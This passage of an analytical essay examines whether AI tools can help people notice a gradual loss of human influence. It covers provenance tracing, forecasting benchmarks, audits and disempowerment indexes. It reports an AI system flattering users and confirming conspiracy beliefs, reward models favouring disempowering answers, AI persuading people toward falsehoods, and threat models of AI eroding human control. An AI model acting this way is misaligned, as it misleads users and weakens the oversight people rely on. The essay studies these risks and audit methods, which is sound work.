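2. It follows the accident claim to a newspaper article, from there to a report by a transport institute, and from there to the report's data, which the company supplied.
3. It looks for connections that nobody has cited, and estimates that two other columns probably took the figure from the same report.
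4. It scores each link in the chain. The institute's score falls because the company funds it, and the three columns count as one source.
5. It puts the result in a public database, where the institute or the drivers' union can dispute any link.
6. A driver who taps the sentence sees a short summary, which says that the company supplied the data and paid for the report.

The figure could still be correct, and the tool wouldn't show the driver that the column doesn't measure his bargaining power. But he would know whom to ask for the accident records. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, though it warns that mistakes could accumulate along the chain. If the tool gets each of five links right 95% of the time, it gets the whole chain right only 77% of the time.

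The cost per person of an AI check depends on how many people use the result. Forethought estimated in late 2025 that a good note on a social media post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Checking the rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost at least $1 per hour of reading, and perhaps hundreds of dollars.

Forethought expects that getting people to use these tools will be harder than building them, because most people won't look for them. Websites could include them, or experts could use them on everyone's behalf, as meteorologists do with satellite data. Most of the benefit might come from deterrence, because a columnist who expects even a few readers to trace his figures has a reason to check them first. This supports Hadshar's view that a few well-equipped people could be enough.

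Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) adds tools for negotiating and for finding allies, so the program covers more than perception. Forethought also says AI could make public understanding much worse, but it left that risk for a later article.

### Can AI forecast well enough to warn people?

The evidence for this hope is strongest in forecasting. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the contest results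 don't depend on his judgment.

A separate series of contests compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table gives the bots' scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
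| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so combining many mediocre systems did not work as well as combining a few good ones.

On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems are now statistically level with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for different questions. The economist Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that giving every event a 50% chance would score 50 and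 perfect foresight would score 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, score closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

Some of the AI systems' skill may also come from people. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price, which reflects what other people expect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters, finds that 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none reliably did better. If people left forecasting to AI, the AI systems might lose a source they depend on.

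A warning about disempowerment would also require harder kinds of forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander describes three in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), including conditional and causal forecasts. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen *if* something else does, such as a council adopting planning software. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A causal forecast has to separate the software's effect from other causes. Residents might lose influence in towns that adopt the software because those towns were already short of money. The institute is studying causal forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

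The third is AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, a forecast that Alexander counts among their failures.

Whether planning software will reduce residents' influence over the next ten years is a difficult question in all three ways, and people have not agreed on how to measure the answer. So although the drivers' union could already buy a good forecast of whether the depot will close by June, it could not buy a reliable one of how much influence its members will have in 2036.

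### Why the tool might hide the problem

Skeptics can accept all this progress and still object to relying on AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. As events become faster and more complicated, people will need AI to understand them.
2. The companies that make the AI gain when people hand more decisions over to it.
3. The AI's errors may therefore favor its makers, or favor using more AI, even if nobody intends this.
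4. People who rely on AI lose practice in the skills they would need to catch these errors.
5. So the more people need the AI, the less able they are to tell whether it is misleading them.

The conclusion follows only if people have no other way to check. But the argument doesn't require a dishonest company, since a firm that kept whichever version of its product customers liked best could end up with one that reassures them.

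The most direct reply is that a well-designed AI would warn us if we were losing influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects such an AI to warn the people who run governments and AI companies. If an executive asked whether a new arrangement would leave him powerless and the AI said yes, he would have a selfish reason to reject it.

That helps the drivers much less, because an honest adviser that helps the company's chief executive keep control may help him do so in ways that harm them. The drivers need an adviser as capable as his, and they need to still be able to act on what it tells them.

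Supporters of the disempowerment thesis also doubt that such advisers would be independent of the institutions they are supposed to judge. A company or government will probably have built the advisers, after years in which weaker AI had already changed what that organization wanted. Supporters also notice that critics tend to rely on one institution to fix another. People who worry about wages expect the state to redistribute money, and people who worry about the state expect culture to restrain it. An AI adviser can't rescue the economy, the state and the culture from outside if all three have shaped it.

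Competition could make even honest advice useless. Two freight companies might both have AI systems that warn that managers are losing control. If one company slows down so its managers can review decisions, the other can let its AI decide immediately and take the slower company's customers. Both companies understood the danger, so seeing it more clearly wouldn't have helped. But the slower company might survive if its customers valued human review, and a regulator could require both companies to slow down. Accurate warnings are therefore most useful to people who can change the rules for everyone.

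*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which most people come to prefer reassuring AI, and developers stop selling AI that is truthful about subjects that embarrass them. The developers don't want to admit this even to themselves, so eventually their own staff have no truthful AI either. The paper considers this scenario coherent but not a very large threat. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to things they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and companies could keep truthful models for internal use.

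The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether truthfulness carries over in this way, and on whether users reward it.

### What happens in real conversations

Anthropic has provided some evidence by studying its own product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Douglas, had coauthored the disempowerment paper.

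The researchers looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" rather than "disempowerment" because a conversation rarely shows what the person did next.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
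| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against his or her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, about society and culture | About 5% |
| The same, about software development | Under 1% |

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research, says the AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases, and these numbers are compatible with that. But about 40% of the conversations were about software, which lowers the overall rate of disempowerment potential. Conversations about society are more relevant to human influence, and about one in 20 of those had at least moderate potential to disempower. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe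 potential to distort beliefs.

Claude did more damage by agreeing with people than by inventing things. In some of the worst conversations, it told users that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. It might similarly tell someone who suspects that AI is secretly taking over his town that he is right, and tell his unworried neighbor that there is nothing to worry about. This flattery would make it harder for the two of them to agree on what was happening, which they would need to do before acting together. It wouldn't consistently hide or exaggerate disempowerment.

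Users seem to like conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, since they gave them a thumbs-up more often than usual. Companies often train AI with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that even one such model, trained to favor honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored the more disempowering answers higher. They add that people may sincerely want to defer to an AI. Among conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

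This research is an attempt to use AI to see what AI is doing to people. Another version of Claude rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a lenient standard, since a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only when the human's rating was "severe". An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. Outsiders can read the instructions the researchers gave Claude, but not the conversations. Anthropic did publish results that don't make its product look good, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more.

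Other research also finds that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. This counts against the hope that customers will keep AI truthful by choosing truthful products.

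### Persuasion works in both directions

AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. Later experiments by some of the same researchers suggested that the AI persuaded people mostly by presenting facts, and that the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

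In 2026, Costello and a larger team told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories. It raised belief in them about as effectively as an AI arguing against them lowered it, and participants liked it more. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead. So persuasive AI doesn't favor the truth by default, but requiring it to be accurate can make it do so.

In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that special training made AI up to 51% more persuasive about politics, and better instructions up to 27%. The most persuasive systems filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A reader who takes a long list of facts as a sign of reliability could therefore trust a less accurate system.

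Ordinary mistakes matter too. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. An assistant that attributes a claim to the wrong source is a poor basis for provenance tracing. Companies have since replaced those models, so the percentages are out of date, and only a new audit can show how much of the problem remains.

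### When relying on AI is like trusting a doctor

People often rely on experts they can't fully evaluate. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls both a patient's medicine and much of what the patient knows about his illness. Medicine manages this dependence with ethical training and rules that protect patients' choices. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, since sailors who use GPS lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. But relying on AI becomes self-defeating when people lose the skills and institutions they need to notice when the AI goes wrong.

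Some tools' results are much easier to check than others'. A driver can confirm in ten minutes that the company funded a report, if the tool links to the institute's accounts. He has to wait until June to check a forecast about the depot. By the time he can check a claim that automation will leave his influence intact in 2036, it may be too late to respond. These tools are therefore safest for finding and connecting evidence, and least safe for the overall judgment that people worried about disempowerment most want.

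Having several providers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three tools each miss a misleading claim 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If they make the same mistakes because they run on the same model, all three will miss it 100 times in 1,000. This is a real concern because an AI forecaster is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude with extra software around it (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Competition can also make things worse if customers choose the tool that flatters them. Rival tools are therefore useful mainly when somebody publishes which ones are accurate.

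Random checks can catch a careless tool more easily than a biased one. Suppose a union checks 50 of the tool's claims at random. If 5% of all its claims are wrong, the union has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the tool is wrong only about its maker, and those errors make up 1% of its claims, the chance falls to 39%. Forethought proposes a better method for this case, called a flip test. An auditor gives the AI the same scenario twice, with the company names swapped. If the AI excuses its maker's conduct but condemns the same conduct by a rival, the auditor has found the bias without knowing in advance which facts to check.

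Forecasts need a record that nobody can alter afterward. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good example. The group, which monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts and explanations from three AI companies alongside predictions from the public and, for some questions, from experts. It keeps questions visible after their outcomes are known, so readers can see who was wrong and why. This can work for questions with a clear outcome, but forecasting a slow loss of human influence would first require an agreed way to measure it.

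Human skill is the hardest of these safeguards to keep, because practice looks like a waste of time once a machine does the job better. A reader with experience of scenario planning raised this objection to Forethought's proposal, arguing that much of the value comes from making decision-makers think about the future together. If software does it for them, they may lose that ability and consider only the four options it gives them. Harford makes the same point about forecasting, and mentions research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarized. Groups can keep some of this benefit with little effort. For instance, the union's members could write down their own predictions before looking at the AI's, then discuss the differences.

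The self-defeat argument therefore holds for a private assistant that assesses whether people are losing power but cites no sources and has no outside audit. It is much weaker against a tool that shows its evidence to people who still know how to evaluate it. But these safeguards depend partly on power. Auditors need access to the models, and unions and newspapers need money to pay people who can do the work without AI. A company that doesn't have to admit auditors could refuse, however well the public understood the risk.

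Researchers could test how quickly relying on AI weakens people's ability to check its claims by giving several hundred local journalists practice investigations every month for a year. One group would work without AI, another would use a tool that linked every claim to a document, and a third would use a tool that gave only answers. In both AI groups, the researchers would plant occasional errors that favored the tool's maker. At the end, everyone would complete an investigation without AI. If only the journalists who got answers without links became worse at catching the errors and at working alone, the tool's design would matter more than whether people relied on AI. If the journalists with links declined just as much because they stopped opening the documents, outside audits and regular practice without AI would have to provide most of the protection. If neither group declined, relying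 on these tools would look much more like ordinary trust in experts.

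## Measuring a society's collective epistemic capacity

Every test proposed so far, whether of leaflets, lessons or AI tools, needs an outcome to measure. Without one, nobody can tell whether a population's ability to notice a loss of influence is falling, or whether a program such as ten years of media-literacy classes has raised it.

Measuring a society's collective epistemic capacity would take two measures, one for the influence people have lost and one for their ability to notice the loss. The Czechoslovaks whom Lukes met knew they lacked influence, while a population that has lost nothing yet might be very bad at noticing a loss. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction for individuals. Someone can see her situation accurately and act on her own values in a world she can't change.

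But the second measure depends on the first. If 60% of a town's residents tell a pollster they are losing influence, this shows good judgment only if they are right.

### Counting lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic indicators include workers' share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much popular content AI produces and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they could track AI's role in courts, policing and policymaking, and how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

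Kulveit and colleagues admit that these systems lack an outside reference point, since there is no second economy that serves people perfectly to compare with the real one. Earlier research on power was easier because it could compare groups. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) presents an index covering 1900 to 2012. Anyone studying women's influence can compare it with men's influence, but humanity as a whole has no such comparison group.

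One alternative is to compare people with their own past. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is roughly what she could have achieved alone minus what she can expect to achieve as she comes to rely on the AI, both judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 70 out of 100 alone and now expects 60, she has lost 10 points. But nobody can observe what she would have achieved alone, and the paper leaves cases where the AI changes what she wants to later work.

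A single number can also hide who has lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that this doesn't show how the influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has half the say they used to have, or one where half the people have none.

The most practical objection to many of these indicators is that they measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Suppose AI plans 80% of the routes at two freight companies. Both have the same adoption figure, even if one lets drivers reject a bad route and the other fires them for doing so.

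The post suggests adding interviews with users and asking whether people can predict what a system will do. It also suggests testing whether human supervisors are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions by sending them examples they ought to flag. A dispatcher who catches only two of 20 dangerous routes, for example, isn't really supervising. A reply adds that supervision can fail in ways this test would miss, such as when staff spot a mistake but stay quiet because they fear legal liability.

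### Who can still settle a decision?

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

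As an invented example, a five-member planning board approves projects by majority vote. The rows after the first show the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think AI can reduce human agency.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions that can approve a project | Human share of their members | All-human minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans vote | 10 groups of three | 100% | 10 |
| Software replaces two members, leaving three human votes | 3 groups of two | 100% | 3 |
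| AI systems take over two of the five votes | 10 groups of three | 60% | 1 |
| Five humans vote, but only on projects that software lets through | 10 groups of four, including the software | 75% | 0 |

Tracking only the human share would miss the second row, where fewer people decide but all of them are human. The change in the last row is harder to detect, because someone counting votes at the meeting would find the board unchanged. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle, since people never learn about the options the AI excluded.

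In the model's worst case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Rule by a small clique of humans would also fit that description, so researchers have to record who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. The method suits boards and committees better than whole societies, partly because the number of groups to check grows so quickly. Five people can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, but 50 people can form more than a quadrillion. Voting records also don't show who decides what a town believes.

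The model's most useful addition is *reversibility*, meaning whether people could take back control of decisions. Boudreaux gives three reasons they might not be able to: the AI systems in control would have to agree, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive and complicated. A town could test reversibility in advance by switching off its planning software for two weeks a year and recording how many applications its staff decided, and how well.

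Boudreaux and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" for new AI models. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that the AI is improving or that people have stopped checking. Planting errors, as in the dispatcher's test, would help tell these apart.

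### An index that has not appeared

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said that his coauthors Deger Turan and Jan Kulveit were working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, to turn the thesis into concrete questions that experts and forecasters could bet on. They do not appear to have published it yet. In July 2026, Metaculus, the forecasting platform Turan runs, listed three other indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AI as capable as people, and threats to American democracy. In October, the website of Kulveit and colleagues had no page for a disempowerment index either.

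In *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss forecasts that overall employment could fall by 2035, which differ strikingly from official projections. If Duvenaud is right that being needed protects people, a disempowerment index should include employment.

*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* shows how such an index might work. It describes 153 forecasting questions, although Metaculus listed only 40 in July 2026. One asked whether a political party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, and 86 people had put the chance at 3.5%. The index rises when such probabilities rise. Anyone can see the questions, and a few biased experts can't easily distort the result. But a forecast-based index depends on forecasters noticing the danger, so it would stay flat if everyone overlooked a slow loss of influence.

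Writing the questions is also difficult. Duvenaud once suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease, because a sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting in person. But it might equally mean that public health had improved. He thinks the basic obstacle is defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

### The fed turkey and the gamed measure

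Duvenaud gives two reasons why even a carefully built index could fail. The first is that disempowered people might be treated well until the end, like a turkey that the farmer feeds every day. Suppose the turkey thinks it equally likely that the farmer is keeping it as a pet or fattening it for dinner. The farmer would feed it every day in either case, so after 300 meals the two possibilities are still equally likely.

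Rising incomes and good public services are weak evidence that people still have influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests following the same systems over time to catch subtle losses of control before the worst effects occur. That helps only if researchers track the right thing. A yearly drill without the software would be more informative than a record of good outcomes, because it tests whether people can still manage without it.

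The second problem is that interested parties will game any measure that matters. Duvenaud's example is the share of national income that goes to humans. If money or rights depended on it, people would fight over whether a mixture of human and AI counted as human, and the figure could stay high because the winners had changed the definition of human.

Ordinary companies could fake good results much sooner. Suppose a law requires a person to approve 90% of a freight company's dispatch decisions. The company hires a clerk who clicks "approve" 1,200 times in an eight-hour day, or once every 24 seconds, and reports full compliance. Planted errors would expose him if the company didn't know which cases were planted. Publishing several measures would also help, since they would be harder to fake all at once. A government that gains from having less dependent voters is a poor choice to run the index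 alone.

### What existing tests say about the public

Nobody has built a measure of collective epistemic capacity, but several instruments measure parts of it. They include political-knowledge tests, the polling company Ipsos's *Perils of Perception* surveys, and PIAAC, the international survey of adult skills that produced the American literacy figures. Others are a Bulgarian research institute's Media Literacy Index, V-Dem's ratings of countries' media, and psychologists' tests of group intelligence.

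| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Political-knowledge tests | Whether people can recall how government works and who runs it | Whether they could find out something new when they needed to |
| Ipsos surveys | How far guesses about a country are from official figures | Whether people noticed a change and know its cause |
| PIAAC | How well adults understand written text | Whether they apply this skill to public affairs |
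| Media Literacy Index | Conditions that may help Europeans resist misinformation | Whether anyone can actually judge a claim |
| V-Dem media indicators | Censorship, harassment of journalists, bias and range of views | Whether the audience learns anything |
| Group-intelligence tests | How well small groups do on a variety of tasks | Whether a population would notice a problem nobody had pointed out |

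Political-knowledge tests are the oldest of these measures. *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* (Delli Carpini and Keeter, 1996) found that Americans knew about as much around 1990 as they had in the 1940s, despite having much more schooling. But a low score doesn't always mean someone can't learn the answer. *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (Prior and Lupia, 2008) found that people scored higher if they earned a dollar for each correct answer or had a day to respond.

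In a 2014 Ipsos survey, Americans guessed on average that 32% of the population were immigrants, when the true figure was 13%. *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2018) offers an explanation that makes this error less alarming. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to avoid extreme answers, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. This habit could also explain part of the gap in climate surveys between most people's views and others' guesses about those views.

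The Media Literacy Index combines press-freedom ratings, teenagers' school test results, the share of people with degrees, trust in others and online participation in government, but it doesn't test media literacy itself. A country could therefore rise in the ranking by improving its mathematics lessons. V-Dem's ratings describe the supply of information in more detail and go back more than a century, but they rely on experts' judgment, which could drift over time.

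Group-intelligence tests come closest to measuring something collective. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in the first of two experiments. This factor was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

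Other researchers soon disputed this. In 2017 Bates and Gupta found that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups, and Credé and Howardson reanalyzed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. A 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups, co-written by Woolley, again supported the factor and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Even if Woolley is right, the researchers told every group what its task was, and much of the difficulty in a slow loss of influence is realizing that there is a task.

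### When agreement is a bad sign

All these instruments would give a good score to a society whose experts agree and whose citizens share their view. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, explains how that could be misleading. He describes four patterns of failure:

- *Synchronization collapse*: people who seem to judge independently rely on the same few sources.
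- *Latent capture*: whoever controls search engines, feeds or AI systems shapes what people come across, without censoring anything.
- *Capability stratification*: a well-equipped minority reasons in ways that the majority can't follow or challenge.
- *Optimization lock-in*: institutions become so good at their current methods that they can no longer question them.

His main example of the first is the American intelligence assessment of 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Sixteen agencies seemed to confirm one another, but most of their claims came from a handful of informants, so their agreement proved little. The same is true when AI tools that run on the same model agree. Suppose six agencies start out undecided and then all reach the same conclusion. If each relied on a separate source that is right 70% of the time, the conclusion is more than 99% likely to be true. If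 they all relied on one such source, it is 70% likely.

Hallgren proposes an "independence score" that measures how much of a report comes from sources that others don't share. Provenance-tracing tools might make this practical. He acknowledges that citations are much easier to see than shared assumptions, and that agreement may reflect accuracy or a common mistake. His paper is an unfinished draft that lacks many citations, and he hasn't calculated the score for Iraq. The patterns are still a useful checklist. For example, latent capture could leave V-Dem's censorship ratings unchanged, and an average test score would hide stratification.

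### An illustration: how long did people take to notice?

Another approach measures noticing directly by recording how long each stage of the response to a past loss of influence took. Tennessee's constitution, for example, required lawmakers to redraw the state's electoral districts every ten years, but they stopped after 1901. As people moved to the cities, urban votes counted for less and less. By about 1960, 37% of voters could elect 20 of the 33 state senators. The lawmakers who could have redrawn the districts owed their seats to the old map.

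The table is an illustration of the method, not a finished study.

| Stage | Tennessee | Data needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss begins | 1911, when lawmakers first missed a redrawing | Population of each district | Researchers choose the starting date in hindsight |
| Experts notice | By 1946, at most 35 years later | Dated articles, testimony and lawsuits | One early critic may not represent most experts |
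| A majority knows | Unknown | The same poll question every few years | The question itself may suggest the answer |
| People know that others know | Unknown | Guesses about how others would answer | Unsure people tend to guess near 50% |
| Action | 1962, 51 years later | Laws and court rulings | The delay may reflect a lack of power |

The 1946 date comes from a lawsuit that the political scientist Kenneth Colegrove brought over similar districts in Illinois. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), it let federal courts hear Tennessee's case, and two years later it required states to draw districts of roughly equal population. Expert ignorance can't explain the 16 years between the two cases, so the time until action is a poor measure of capacity. Researchers should report that time separately from the three stages of noticing.

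The two unknown entries are a bigger problem. If nobody asked Tennesseans in 1950 what they knew about their districts and what they thought their neighbors knew, nobody can find out now. Researchers who want these figures for AI need to collect them early. Most polls on AI still cover other worries, and the CBS News headline about a scenario "you've never heard of" doesn't measure how many people have heard of it.

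Comparing many such cases would show whether societies are getting faster or slower at noticing losses, but the comparison would be seriously biased because it would leave out losses that nobody has noticed yet. A loss that began in 2020 can appear in a 2026 study only if someone noticed it within six years, whereas one that began in 1911 could have gone unnoticed for 50. This would make recent societies look quicker than they are. Researchers could reduce the bias by counting only losses noticed within six years, whatever decade they began in, and comparing them with a list of changes drawn from old records instead of from famous scandals.

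Any proposed measure of capacity should pass a test before governments spend money on improving capacity. Researchers could score several hundred towns, then track local changes they could document exactly, such as how many council decisions software makes or how many happen in closed meetings. Every six months, they would ask residents what had changed, who had gained from it and what they thought their neighbors believed. They would include some towns where nothing had changed, to identify people who always report a loss. If residents of high-scoring towns noticed real changes sooner without raising more false alarms, the score would be measuring something useful. If a training program raised the score but residents noticed changes no sooner, the program would only have taught them to score well. If they noticed changes sooner but were no better at keeping their say over decisions, the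 measure would have worked, but the case for improving perception first would be weaker.
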